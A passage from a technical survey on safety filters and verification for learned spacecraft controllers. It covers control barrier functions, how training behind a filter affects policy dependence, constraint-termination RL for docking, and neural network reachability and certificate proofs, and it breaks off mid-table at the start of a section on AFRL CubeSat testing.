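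Another gap remains at low speed. A craft at rest 1 cm outside the sphere satisfies the condition whatever the policy commands, because $h$ is not yet changing. One second of full thrust carries it 4.2 cm forward, across the boundary. A sampled-data margin closes the gap by moving the boundary outwards by the distance that a full cycle of thrust and the following stop would use:

$$\tfrac12aT^2+\frac{(aT)^2}{2a}=aT^2=8.3\ \text{cm}.$$

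Whenever the craft is inside this margin, the filter applies full braking. At ten checks a second the margin is less than a millimetre.

Filters that predict an escape usually test the predicted path only at separate points, so they can miss a violation between two points, as the trajectory optimiser can. Hobbs and colleagues suggest spacing the points more closely or tightening the limits. The boxes that Abate and colleagues compute cover continuous time, but their proof neglects computation time. This is reasonable when the computation takes one millisecond out of a hundred, but would not be on a much slower processor.

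Old data cause the same harm as late checks. With OPS-SAT's worst delay, 13.35 seconds, a craft moving at 1 m/s would travel more than 13 m on a single reading. Telemetry should therefore include the age of every measurement and a count of missed cycles, and the filter needs a time limit after which it stops using the last reading. Hobbs and colleagues add that the software passing messages between programs affects a learned controller's behaviour, so tests of the control algorithm alone will not reveal these delays.

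### Errors in the filter, and starting outside the safe set

In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" A second filter that supervised the first would need a third to supervise it. They propose keeping the switching logic simple, verifying its parts separately and using mathematical tools that check software against a formal specification. These tools cannot find a mistake in the specification itself, such as the missing division by mass in the 2021 docking proof.

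Settings need as much care as code. Correcting a missing unit conversion in a simulation led the DART team to lower a navigation gain shortly before launch. The lower gain made the software rely too heavily on its own predictions. Under schedule pressure, the team did not test the change adequately. Investigators later showed that the original gain would have broken the cycle of resets.

The guarantee also does not cover a craft that is already outside the safe set, perhaps because an operator switched the filter on too late. The optimisation may then have no solution. Hobbs and colleagues advise a backup controller that drives the craft back towards the set, and a buffer inside the boundary so that a small disturbance does not push the craft out. If a collision has become unavoidable, a manoeuvre that reduces the damage could be better than returning to the safe set.

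### Limits nobody wrote down

The craft in the stopping example brakes by firing thrusters towards its target. The exhaust could push the target or dirty its solar panels, but the filter enforces only a keep-out limit, so it may order that burn. Its log would show no violation, and the first sign of trouble might be a drop in the target's power.

Hobbs and colleagues use the word "innocuity" for freedom from such side effects. Many of the F-16 system's requirements serve this purpose, including a ban on automatic recoveries during landing and aerial refuelling. Vague limits leave similar gaps. NASA found that DART's collision-avoidance requirements could be interpreted in many ways, some of which would not have produced a working system. The remedy is a hazard analysis that includes the people responsible for neighbouring systems, because improving the filter will not add a limit missing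 from its list.

### When no command is admissible

Suppose the engineers now write down the missing limit, which forbids firing towards the target within 15 m of the sphere. When the spacecraft is 10 m from the sphere and approaching at 1 m/s, a filter with a decay rate of 0.2 per second requires at least 0.2 N of braking. Braking means firing towards the target, so no command satisfies both limits, even though each is sensible.

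Under the new limit, a craft heading straight for the sphere from inside 15 m cannot stop at all, and a better optimiser would not change that. That state no longer belongs to the safe set, so the craft has to stop or turn aside before it comes within 15 m. Adding a limit therefore means recomputing the safe set as well as adding a line to the quadratic program.

The difficulty grows with the number of limits. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026) simulated the capture of a tumbling target, with limits based on ESA's guidelines for close approaches. They used separate filters for the craft's path, attitude and robot arm. Each later filter receives the safe commands that the earlier ones chose and allows for their effects. This keeps the problem each filter solves small and accounts for how the arm's motion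 turns the body. The craft operated safely in randomised simulations at various tumbling rates. However, passing commands along does not by itself ensure that the last filter still has an admissible command, so this must be proved separately. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) list feasibility under hard barrier filters among the field's open problems.

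In flight, the solver's status shows the conflict. Engineers can record every cycle in which the solver found no solution, how far the craft exceeded each soft limit, and how long the backup controller was in control.

### Safe but stuck

Kushwaha and Biron name deadlock as another open problem. A filter can hold a craft beside the keep-out sphere by cancelling the thrust that the policy keeps commanding, much as the governor holds a camera at the edge of the Sun cone. The craft may stay there until its fuel or power runs low, while telemetry shows the filter intervening steadily and the craft making no progress.

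Safety margins can cause the same result. A filter that subtracts a possible range error of 0.5 m from every reading will stop a craft half a metre short of its docking port. Breeden and Panagou solved this for two simulated cases, landing on an asteroid and docking in low Earth orbit. They defined docking as arrival within set tolerances, since disturbances prevent a craft from settling at one exact point, and designed a controller that provably keeps the craft safe and docks it in finite time under any permitted disturbance.

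That second proof depends on the controller, so it does not hold when a learned policy replaces that controller. A simple substitute for the proof is a timer that switches to a classical controller, or commands a withdrawal, when the spacecraft has made no progress for a set period.

### Filters in unfamiliar surroundings

Distribution shift, a change to surroundings that a policy did not meet in training, should not affect a filter whose assumptions still hold. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) measured its effect in practice on a four-legged ground robot. Their filter corrects the policy's requested speed and turning rate ten times a second. It simulates a four-second stop and checks it against 120 laser range readings at 20 moments, which makes 2,400 conditions. It then merges these into a single, slightly stricter condition that it can solve with a formula.

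The team trained policies on five obstacle maps and ran them on three new maps in simulation. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall. The team trained and tested each policy with the arrangement shown.

| Arrangement | More obstacles, similar layout | Narrower passages | New shapes, tightest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65.8% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
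| Filter based on present clearance | 41.0% | 56.8% | 82.0% |
| Filter that predicts a stop | 1.2% | 11.4% | 38.6% |

On the training maps, the predicting filter's failure rate was 0.3%. On the hardest new map, the rate was more than a hundred times higher, and the simpler filter was hardly better than no filter. Another method that Cinun and Hu tested failed in 53.6% of runs on that map and ran out of time in a further 15.4%.

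The predicting filter's safety theorem assumes that the filter acts continuously, that its simplified model matches the robot, and that a command satisfying the merged condition always exists. The last assumption fails in tight spaces. The filter requires the robot to be able to stop where an ellipse of about 2.4 by 2.0 m around it is clear of obstacles, which is impossible inside a gap narrower than 2 m. The failure rates count collisions and falls together, so they do not show how often the failed assumption was the cause.

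The numbers on walking and falling do not transfer to spacecraft, but the test method does. Before the spacecraft flies, engineers can run its filter in conditions that break the filter's assumptions one at a time and learn which violations its margins can tolerate.

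## Training the policy with or without the filter

Engineers can train a policy with the safety filter running or add the filter afterwards, because the filter works the same way in either case. The choice affects how well the policy performs its task behind the filter and how it behaves if the filter fails. A policy trained behind a filter may come to depend on it, because training never exposes the policy to the results of its own unsafe commands.

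### What the policy learns from each arrangement

The arrangements differ in what the learning algorithm records about each command. In the stopping example, with the craft 10 m from the keep-out sphere and closing at 1 m/s, the optimisation filter changed a command of 1 N towards the target into 0.2 N of braking.

If engineers add the filter only at deployment, the simulator carries out the 1 N command during training. When the craft enters the sphere, the policy loses reward and learns to avoid the command. Training this way is often acceptable because simulated collisions do no damage, but the policy does not train with a filter that changes its commands.

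If the filter is active and the algorithm records the policy's own request, the training data link a request for 1 N towards the target to the result of gentle braking. A request for 0.5 N or no thrust would have led to the same braking and the same reward, so training does not steer the policy towards either, and the policy comes to depend on the filter. Without the filter, two seconds of the requested 1 N thrust would leave the craft unable to stop outside the sphere.

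Engineers can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. A fixed penalty teaches the policy that all three requests are bad, but not that zero thrust is closer to safe than 1 N. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction teaches both. Alternatively, engineers can record the corrected command, as if the policy itself had chosen to brake at 0.2 N.

The last arrangement uses no filter and ends the episode when the spacecraft breaks a limit, so the policy loses all the reward it could still have earned.

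A policy's dependence on the filter does no harm while the filter works. But the filter's guarantee no longer holds if its assumptions are wrong, and a policy that flies safely without the filter then offers some protection. Such a policy also triggers fewer corrections, and corrections can use extra time and fuel.

### The 2022 ablation study

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies, removing parts of the system one at a time to find out what each contributed. They had tried to replicate earlier claims for safe training methods and found unfair comparisons, such as tuning only the new method or giving it easier starting positions. Once they corrected for these, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

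The simplest task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. The other two were docking tasks, one in two dimensions and one in three. A 12 kg craft started at rest 100 to 150 m from its target and had to come within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s, while obeying the distance-based speed limit from earlier docking studies. It earned 0.0125 points for each metre it closed and 1 point for docking, and lost 1 point for crashing, straying too far or running out of time.

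The team compared five arrangements: no filter, no filter but a penalty for broken limits, a filter, a filter with a penalty, and a filter with the corrected command recorded. For docking, they tried four kinds of filter (explicit switching, implicit switching, explicit optimising and implicit optimising). They used two learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from actions that the current policy has just chosen, while soft actor-critic (SAC) also reuses old experience and favours untried actions. They trained each combination from ten random seeds, then tested every policy 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

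The table gives the share of test runs in which PPO policies docked, first with the filter on and then with it removed.

| Task and filter used in training | Trained without a penalty | Trained with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit switching | 85% → 83% | 88% → 89% |
| 2D, explicit optimisation | 96% → 23% | 93% → 80% |
| 2D, implicit switching | 92% → 34% | 73% → 46% |
| 2D, implicit optimisation | 96% → 19% | 95% → 77% |
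| 3D, explicit switching | 60% → 55% | 94% → 93% |
| 3D, explicit optimisation | 68% → 54% | 89% → 89% |
| 3D, implicit switching | 50% → 44% | 89% → 92% |
| 3D, implicit optimisation | 3% → 0% | 3% → 0% |

Some policies clearly depended on the filter, and the penalty usually reduced this dependence. However, policies trained with the same settings differed, which Hamilton and colleagues attribute to the random seed.

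The docking rate can also fail to show that a policy depends on the filter. In the first row, policies trained without a penalty docked almost as often after the team removed the filter, but they broke a limit in 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Policies trained with the penalty broke a limit in about one step per run.

Hamilton and colleagues recommend explicit switching for training, arguing that it intervenes late and so lets the policy explore more. Their reward values suggest another explanation. The penalty was only 0.001 points for an intervention but at least 0.1 for a step over the speed limit. In the 2D task, the implicit switching filter kept the craft under the limit, so a policy could rely on it 108 times per run and lose only about 0.1 points in total. The explicit switching filter held the craft so close to the limit that, judging by the scores, most interventions also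 incurred the larger penalty. With both penalties in force, policies trained with this filter cut their interventions from 242 per run to about one. The team left the effect of the penalty's size for future work.

The last row of the table points to a problem with the filter itself. It intervened at practically every step, and policies from three different training arrangements had identical average scores when it was active. Policies trained without a filter, but with a penalty for breaking limits, docked in 80% of runs when no filter was active and in only 3% with this one. More training could not have fixed the low docking rate, because the policy's commands had almost no effect on the craft.

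Results also varied by chance. The team retrained the unfiltered policies for each filter type, although their training didn't involve a filter. In the 2D task, this produced four groups of policies trained the same way, with a penalty. Without a filter, they docked in 68%, 69%, 76% and 93% of runs. A difference of 20 percentage points between two arrangements may therefore be due to chance. The large drops in the table are more reliable because they come from comparing the same policies with and without the filter.

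Recording the corrected command worked badly with PPO, whose policies docked in at most 3% of runs. PPO assumes that the current policy chose every recorded action. If a corrected command scores worse than expected, PPO makes it less likely, which can push the policy's output further from the safe command. With explicit switching in 2D, the average correction reached 13 N, although the thrusters could deliver only 1 N. SAC handled corrected commands well on the pendulum but rarely docked in any arrangement, partly because the reward values had been chosen for PPO. The evidence that PPO benefits more from filters is therefore weak.

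Training without a filter and penalising broken limits gave the most consistent results overall. Where training itself has to be safe, the team recommends a filter with a penalty. This includes controllers that learn on real hardware, as HOPAS was meant to do in orbit.

### Inspection with nine limits

In their 2024 inspection study, Dunlap and colleagues trained a PPO policy with a filter on a harder task, controlling both position and attitude under nine limits. The results reported earlier compared policies trained and tested with the filter against policies trained and tested without it, so the training and testing conditions changed together. To separate their effects, engineers also need to test the policies trained with the filter after removing it, and the policies trained without the filter after adding it.

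The study also tested running the filter more often than the network during training. At full torque, the simulated craft reaches its spin limit of 2° per second in two seconds from rest, so the filter has to act quickly. A network that acts less often has fewer decisions to learn over an inspection of about 3,000 seconds. However, the filter may then change the network's command several times before the network acts again, which makes it harder for the network to learn which command led to which result.

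### CBF-RL: later evidence on dependence

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, returned to the question with a penalty that depends on the size of the correction. Their main comparison used a simulated agent that had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. The agent commands its velocity $v$ directly, and $h$ is its distance from the nearest obstacle or wall. With $a=\nabla h$, $b=-\alpha h$ and a decay rate of $\alpha$, the CBF condition is $a^{\top}v\ge b$. For a single limit like this, the filter needs no solver. It replaces an unsafe command with

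$$v_{\text{safe}}=v+\frac{b-a^{\top}v}{\|a\|^2}\,a ,$$

which makes it cheap enough to run in 4,096 simulations at once. The reward includes the term

$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\min(a^{\top}v-b,\,0)+e^{-\|v-v_{\text{safe}}\|^2/\sigma^2}-1 .$$

The first part grows with how far the request violates the safety condition. The rest is zero when the request is safe and approaches −1 as the correction grows, at a rate set by $\sigma$.

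The team tested the policies in 1,000 random environments. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal.

| Used in training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

These results confirm the 2022 finding that training behind a filter without a penalty can create strong dependence on it. Without its filter, such a policy did worse than one trained with no safety measures. The penalty removed most of this dependence. The results also support the view that the penalty matters more than the filter, since adding the filter during training raised unfiltered success by only 0.8 points, which is well within chance for 1,000 runs. With random disturbances added to the motion, the gap widened to about four points, 91.7% against 87.6%.

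Yang and colleagues conclude that their method allows a policy to be deployed safely without a run-time filter. They also ran a humanoid robot without one, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with 30 cm steps. In the navigation test, however, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, which would be too high for a spacecraft near a station. A spacecraft also has a harder problem because it cannot change its velocity instantly.

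### Ending the reward when a limit is broken

Other researchers leave the filter out of both training and flight. *CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", introduced a method for walking robots that cuts off future reward with a probability that depends on the size of the violation:

$$\delta=\max_i\ p_i\,\min\left(\frac{c_i}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\right).$$

Here $c_i$ is the amount by which the robot breaks limit $i$, or zero if it obeys it. The scale $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations, so smaller violations still count as the policy improves. The simulation continues, and only the calculation of future reward stops. *SoloParkour* (2024), which uses the same method, sets the maximum probability $p_i$ to 1 for hard limits and raises it gradually for soft ones, so that the robot can explore agile movements early in training.

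Suppose a policy earns $r$ points per step while the termination probability stays at $\delta$. With a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count slightly less, the total is worth

$$V=\frac{(1-\delta)\,r}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)} .$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, this is $100r$ when the policy obeys every limit, $8.3r$ when $\delta$ stays at 0.1, and $2.3r$ when it stays at 0.3. Long violations are therefore heavily penalized, but the policy may still benefit from short ones. A single step with $\delta=0.1$ reduces the reward from that point on by 10%, so the policy gains if the violation raises that reward by more than about 11%.

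### A refuelling craft with 17 limits and no monitor

Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026), in *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, used this approach for a small servicing craft that docks with a client satellite and transfers propellant. The docking phase has 17 limits, drawn from ESA's guidelines for close approaches, the vehicles' interfaces and their resource budgets. They include an approach corridor with a half-angle of 30° and a limit on closing speed that depends on range. Enforcement of the limits increases over the first half of training, while the conditions for a successful capture become stricter. In this design, the craft carries a single network with 75,273 parameters and no monitor or solver.

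In simulation, the policy captured the client in 78.7% of episodes, with a spread of 21.1 percentage points. The spread probably describes differences between training runs, in which case some policies did much worse than the average. It is too small to describe differences between single episodes, because a yes-or-no result with this average has a standard deviation of 41 points.

For comparison, the team flew a classical LQR controller along a planned approach path. The controller captured the client every time but broke limits in 33.1% of steps. The policy's aggregate violation rate was a third of the LQR's, or about 11% of steps if 33.1% is the LQR's aggregate rate.

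Training with limits made violations less frequent but did not prevent them or bound their size, because a termination probability affects only what the policy learns, not the commands it sends in flight. The training also did not ensure that the policy completed its task. Whether fewer violations are worth a missed capture depends on which limits are involved. A craft that fails to capture but waits at a safe distance can try again, whereas breaking the closing-speed limit just before contact may damage both vehicles. An aggregate rate over 17 limits does not distinguish these two risks.

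The LQR is also easy to beat on safety because its quadratic cost cannot express such limits. Combining it with a filter, as Meinert and colleagues did, would make the comparison fairer.

### Policies that hover outside the dock

Such policies may fail to capture partly because stopping just short of the target can earn more reward than docking. *SCoCaT* (Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues, 2026) calls this feasibility collapse. In its task, a craft within half a metre of its goal must move slower than 5 cm/s. A policy that is still learning often enters too fast and loses its future reward, while hovering outside earns nearly as much as being inside, at no risk. By the formula above, if entering the goal means a constant termination probability of 0.3, the reward per step there has to be more than 40 times the reward for hovering. The craft can still dock safely by entering slowly, but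 the policy may stop entering the goal before it learns to do so.

A simulated CubeSat trained with ordinary terminations entered the docking corridor in only 3.7% of episodes and never completed the task. It complied with its limits 97.1% of the time, partly because the strictest limits rarely apply to a craft that stays outside the dock.

To fix this, the team added a second critic, a network used only in training that predicts future success. Its reward is one point for every step in which the craft meets the docking tolerances, and terminations do not cut off these points. The algorithm adds this critic's signal to the ordinary one when it updates the policy. Completion rose to 79.4%, but compliance fell to 94.5%, entirely because of violations of a soft limit on line of sight. PPO without any limits succeeded more often but complied only 83.9% of the time.

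Some filters need little computing power. Meinert and colleagues ran theirs on a small microcontroller, and an explicit switching filter needs no solver. Arora and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they argue for leaving out the filter because solvers and monitors need more computing power than small satellites have. Engineers can train a better policy with terminations or a success signal and still put a filter behind it.

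### A procedure for training and testing

The following procedure applies these results to a policy that will fly behind a filter.

1. Train one group of policies without the filter but with a penalty for broken limits, and another with the filter and a penalty that grows with the correction. Use the same starting states and tuning effort for both, and at least ten random seeds.
2. At every step, log the observation, the requested command, the command sent, the safety margin, the limit that caused any correction and the solver's status. Log each part of the reward separately, to show whether the penalty is large enough to matter. With PPO, train on the requested command.
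3. Test every policy in simulation with the filter on and off, from identical starting states. Compare task success, steps in violation, the largest violation and fuel use. If either success or safety gets much worse without the filter, the policy depends on it.
4. Put the policies trained without a filter behind it. If they succeed alone but fail there, and the log shows corrections at nearly every step, examine the filter before retraining anything.
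5. Repeat the tests with the filter late, briefly absent or using a wrong value for the braking thrust. These faults are more likely in flight than a filter that never runs.
6. Choose the network to fly from its own results, because the average over ten seeds may hide one that depends heavily on the filter.

Engineers should retrain a policy that depends on the filter too much for the mission, usually with a larger penalty or one that grows with the size of the correction. If the policy stops short of its goal, strengthening the reward for success works better than increasing the safety penalty. After changing the limits, the actuators or the filter's settings, engineers should repeat the tests and retrain if the results get worse. The retrained network must then pass all the tests again, because it can depend on the filter in ways the previous network did not.

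## Proving properties of the network itself

A proof, unlike a test campaign, can cover every state in a region. A trained network is an exactly known function, so software can bound its commands over that region. Predicting a flight is harder, because each command changes the state the network uses to compute the next one.

### Bounding the output over a box of inputs

Take the craft from the stopping example, at a distance $d$ from the keep-out sphere and closing at speed $v$. Suppose a tiny network with two hidden units computes the thrust $u$ towards the target, in newtons:

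$$h_1=\max(0,\,d-10v),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,d-10v-2),\qquad u=h_1-h_2-1.$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$ is called a ReLU, and most verification tools support it. This network commands full thrust when the craft is far away relative to its speed and full braking when $d\le10v$. It brings the craft to rest 1 m outside the sphere.

An engineer wants to know every command the network can give when the craft is 11 to 12 m away and closing at 0.9 to 1.0 m/s. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries the smallest and largest possible values through the network:

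1. The quantity $d-10v$ lies between $11-10=1$ and $12-9=3$.
2. So $h_1$ lies between 1 and 3, and $h_2$ between 0 and 1.
3. So $u$ lies between $1-1-1=-1$ and $3-0-1=2$.

These bounds are correct but too wide. The upper one combines $h_1=3$ with $h_2=0$, although $h_2$ is always 1 when $h_1$ is 3.

An exact verifier avoids this by splitting the problem into cases. The first unit is active throughout the box, but the second may not be. If the second is inactive, $u=d-10v-1$, which lies between 0 and 1. If it is active, the terms in $d$ and $v$ cancel and $u=1$. The true range is therefore 0 to 1 N. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, and the general problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method may take exponential time in the worst case.

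Many tools use a cheaper method that encloses each undecided unit between straight lines. With $a=d-10v-2$, which lies between −1 and 1 here,

$$a\le h_2\le\tfrac12(a+1),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tfrac12(a+1)\le u\le1.$$

This again gives 0 to 1 N. In larger networks the lines leave some slack, which engineers can reduce by splitting the box into smaller ones.

Such bounds can prove that a network never commands more than 1 N, or always commands braking in a given region. They cover one command at a time and do not show where a series of commands takes the spacecraft.

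### Chaining the bounds through the dynamics

Reachability analysis follows the craft over time by putting the bounds on the command into the equations of motion. For the 12 kg craft and one-second steps, ignoring orbital motion,

$$d^+=d-v-\frac{u}{24},\qquad v^+=v+\frac{u}{12}.$$

After one step from the starting box, the distance lies between 9.96 and 11.1 m and the speed between 0.9 and 1.08 m/s. These ranges form a new box, which becomes the input for the next step.

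The boxes soon become too large to be useful. After eight steps, the box includes every distance from 0.3 to 6.8 m, and after nine it overlaps the sphere. Simulated flights from the four corners of the starting box are all between 5.0 and 5.5 m away after eight seconds and never reach the sphere. The calculation fails to prove that the craft avoids the sphere, even though it uses the exact range of commands at every step. A box records only the extremes of each variable, so it includes a fast craft under full thrust, although the network commands full thrust only when the craft is slow for its distance.

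Practical tools therefore use shapes that preserve some of the relationships between variables. Splitting the starting box into smaller pieces also helps, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables, as does the number of cells in the grids used to compute safe sets. The result covers only the period analysed, unless the last set of states lies inside a set already proven safe.

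The annual ARCH-COMP competition shows what these tools can handle. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) records speed-ups of up to a factor of ten, but the 2026 competition used the same 12 problems as the year before (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). In one problem, the tool must determine whether a simple wheeled vehicle reaches its goal within 10 seconds from anywhere in a 5 cm square. Another covers 20 seconds of an oscillating cart's motion, described by four state variables. The simulated spacecraft inspections described earlier lasted much longer, about 3,000 seconds.

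In the previous year's competition, one of the five tools could model only a network that updates its command continuously. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) attributes conflicting results on two problems, including attitude control, to this difference. A proof for a continuous controller may not apply to one like InnoCube's, which holds each command for a second.

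### Reachability on the docking benchmark

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) tried several methods on a standard two-dimensional docking benchmark, which Hamilton and colleagues also used in their ablation study. Its state has two position variables and two velocity variables. The craft must obey the speed limit that grows with distance and, in this version, reach a square 0.7 m wide around the target.

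Ordinary forward reachability failed because the team could not find a sequence of sets that ended inside the square. They then divided a region 20 m wide into cells and drew an arrow from each cell to every cell the craft could reach in one step. Docking would be certain if the arrows formed no loops and none left the region. But the team found loops however finely they divided the region, and every cell had a path leading out. An arrow means only that some state in one cell leads to some state in the next, so a chain of arrows may not correspond to any real flight.

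The team went further with a method called k-induction. They proved that from every state within 25 m of the target on each axis and with velocity components of at most 0.2 m/s, either the distance or the speed falls within 12 steps. They measured distance and speed by adding the absolute values of the position and velocity components, respectively. The check took about 3.8 hours over 71 subregions, not counting attempts that timed out.

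This result is weaker than the verified liveness described in the paper's abstract, which would mean that the craft eventually reaches its goal. It implies that the craft moves towards the target at some point, but Mandal and colleagues leave to future work the proof that it keeps getting closer. The argument also depends on the checked property holding in every state the craft visits, and the check does not show that the craft stays in the region.

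Even this partial result required a different network. The original network had two layers of 256 units and failed the check. With the craft about half a metre from the target on each axis, the network steered it steadily away before turning it back. The team reduced the layers to 20 units, switched to ReLUs, removed two inputs and changed the reward to favour direct approaches.

### Certificates checked one step at a time

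A certificate avoids the long chain of sets. It is a function $V$ of the state, like the Lyapunov function in the PD proof, except that here a second neural network represents it. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, require three things of it, for some constants $\alpha>\beta$ and $\varepsilon>0$:

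- **Start:** $V(x)\le\beta$ in every starting state.
- **Danger:** $V(x)\ge\alpha$ in every unsafe state.
- **Decrease:** $V(x)-V(x^+)\ge\varepsilon$ in every state outside the goal where $V(x)\le\beta$. Here $x^+$ is the state one step later under the policy.

The barrier part of the certificate proves that a craft starting with $V\le\beta$ never reaches an unsafe state, because $V$ would have to rise to $\alpha$ first. The Lyapunov part proves that the craft eventually reaches the goal. Otherwise $V$ would have to keep falling forever, which is impossible because it has a lowest value. The verifier has to examine only one step, but the conclusion covers a flight of any length.

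A loop of training and checking produces the certificate:

1. Train a policy by RL in the usual way.
2. Train the policy and the certificate together on sampled states until no sample breaks a condition.
3. Run a verifier, here a program called Marabou, to search the whole region for a state that breaks one.
4. If the verifier finds such a counterexample, add points near it to the training data and return to step 2. If it proves that none exists, stop.

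Step 3 is essential. For starting positions within 2 m, the loop took three to ten rounds because networks that met the conditions at every sample still broke them elsewhere. The loop also changes the policy, so the certified network is not the one that RL produced.

The docking problem suits this method because the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations are linear. The policy, motion and certificate therefore combine into one piecewise-linear function, which Marabou can analyse case by case. The policy has 40 hidden units and the certificate has 60, and the decrease condition evaluates the certificate twice, so each query contains 160 ReLUs. The speed limit is curved, so the team replaced it with a slightly stricter piecewise-linear limit. Rotation would be harder because its equations multiply together the rates about different axes. In their companion paper, Mandal and colleagues tried polar coordinates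 for the docking problem but abandoned them when the equations became too nonlinear to verify.

### What the docking certificates cover

The team first tried to certify a single policy for a craft starting at rest in a square around the target. With a plain certificate, one of 25 runs succeeded within 12 hours, and that run covered only starts within 1 m of the target on each axis. The team then fixed the certificate's value in advance for goal states and unsafe states, which left less to learn in training. With this change, 12 of 25 runs succeeded, including two of the five for starts within 3 m, but none for starts in larger squares.

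The team extended the certified region by chaining certificates. They certified a policy for a small square, then trained another to bring the craft from a larger square into states that the first certificate covers. A simple switch selects the policy. With five policies, they proved that the craft docks safely from rest anywhere within 11 m on each axis. This took about 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five runs at each stage. Three of the five runs for the first stage did not finish within the time limit.

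The original benchmark starts the craft up to 150 m away. The certified square makes up about 0.7% of the area within that distance. The proof covers the speed limit and a boundary 1 m outside the starting square, but not attitude, fuel, disturbances or measurement errors.

The guarantee of arrival also allows a very long flight. In the published settings, $V$ must fall by only $10^{-7}$ per step, from a maximum of 1, and its lowest value is at most −10. The proof's general formula therefore gives a time limit of at least 110 million steps, or about three and a half years at one step per second. Most of the networks simulated before certification docked in 50 to 60 steps on average, but the certificate does not prove that they will always dock that quickly.

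The formula printed in both papers for the craft's next velocity also appears to be wrong. It uses thrust along one axis where the equations of motion require thrust along the other. As printed, it implies that 1 N of thrust would change the velocity by 162 m/s in one step. The software presumably uses the correct formula, since the craft docks in simulation, but a verifier cannot detect a physically wrong model.

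A network with two layers of 64 units docked and stayed within the speed limit in all 4,000 simulated runs starting within 10 m on each axis, so its failure rate is below about 0.08% with 95% confidence. A network with two layers of 32 units also docked every time but stayed within the speed limit in only 5% of runs. Simulation can assess much larger networks than the verifier can, but it cannot rule out a rare failure.

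### Newer claims of scalable safety

Hobbs and colleagues judge that formal verification of neural networks is impractical for complex spacecraft control because it works only for small state spaces and short time horizons. The docking results support the limit on state space, since they involve four state variables, whereas a craft that controls both position and attitude has 13, and InnoCube's network takes 39 inputs. The limit on time horizons applies to reachability but not to certificates, which cover flights of any length. In their 2026 review, Kushwaha and Biron also say that the main obstacles to scaling up certificate methods are high-dimensional systems and systems whose full state the controller cannot observe.

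*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) reports 100% safety on systems with up to ten state variables. This seems to contradict the previous point, but the paper's proof does not analyse what the policy network learned. The policy's last layer is an implicit optimisation filter. The method's small proven set relies on a simple linear controller, and its backup controller is a second learned policy that needs no proof of its own.

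Yun and colleagues tested this method on a lane-keeping vehicle and a quadrotor flying a loop, but not on a spacecraft. It could in principle suit a spacecraft, because a craft at rest directly ahead of or behind its target in a circular orbit is in equilibrium, and engineers could build the small proven set there. The guarantee would still assume exactly known dynamics and no disturbances, and it would cover safety but not docking. The method extends what filters can do, but it does not ease the limits on proving properties of the network itself.

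### Proving the network or proving the filter

Changing a single weight invalidates a proof about the network. If the proof uses a certificate, engineers need to recheck only the decrease condition, because the start and danger conditions do not involve the policy. If the check fails, they can resume the training loop from the old certificate. A filter's safety proof still holds after any retraining. Engineers need to review both proofs if the thrusters, the craft's mass or the limits change.

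A certificate for the network can prove that the craft will reach its goal as well as stay safe. A filter cannot guarantee that the craft will reach its goal, as the telescope runs that never settled showed. To check whether a policy and its filter could together leave the craft stuck, engineers have to include the filter in the loop that the verifier checks, which makes the query larger.

In flight, a certificate needs no onboard computation, but it guarantees nothing if a disturbance pushes the craft out of the certified region. A filter uses computing time in every cycle but can respond to each new measurement. Its guarantee also has a limited range.

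Engineers could combine network verification with a safety filter by using a small certified network as the filter's backup controller and the network's certified region as the backup set. A larger, unproven policy could then fly most of the approach, while the filter checked that the craft could still reach a region from which docking is proven. For the docking benchmark, that region would include every state in which the craft is at rest within 11 m of the target on each axis.

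## Testing on the ground and in a first flight: the AFRL CubeSat

Proofs about a network or a filter apply to a model of the spacecraft, and only tests can show whether the real computer, wheels and sensors behave like that model. Hobbs and colleagues took a learned attitude controller through a series of tests, from a textbook simulation to orbit on a 6U CubeSat, a satellite the size of six 10 cm cubes. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes the three-year research programme at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) that the controller came from. The network chose waypoints, and a conventional controller turned the satellite to them. The satellite had to keep a sensor pointed within 30° of a mission direction and at least 45° from the Sun.

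### What each stage can reveal

Hobbs and colleagues test the controller in a closed loop at every stage, so its commands affect the data it receives next. Conventional tests of spacecraft software often play recorded data into the flight computer and check that the program runs correctly. Because recorded data do not respond to commands, engineers cannot learn from these tests how a controller behaves. For example, a network might send each new waypoint before the craft has settled from the last turn. The craft in the recording would settle anyway, but in a closed-loop simulation engineers would see that it never does.

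| Stage | What it adds | What it can newly reveal | Use in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Textbook equations of motion | Poor training, and rare conditions in which the policy fails | Thousands of runs |
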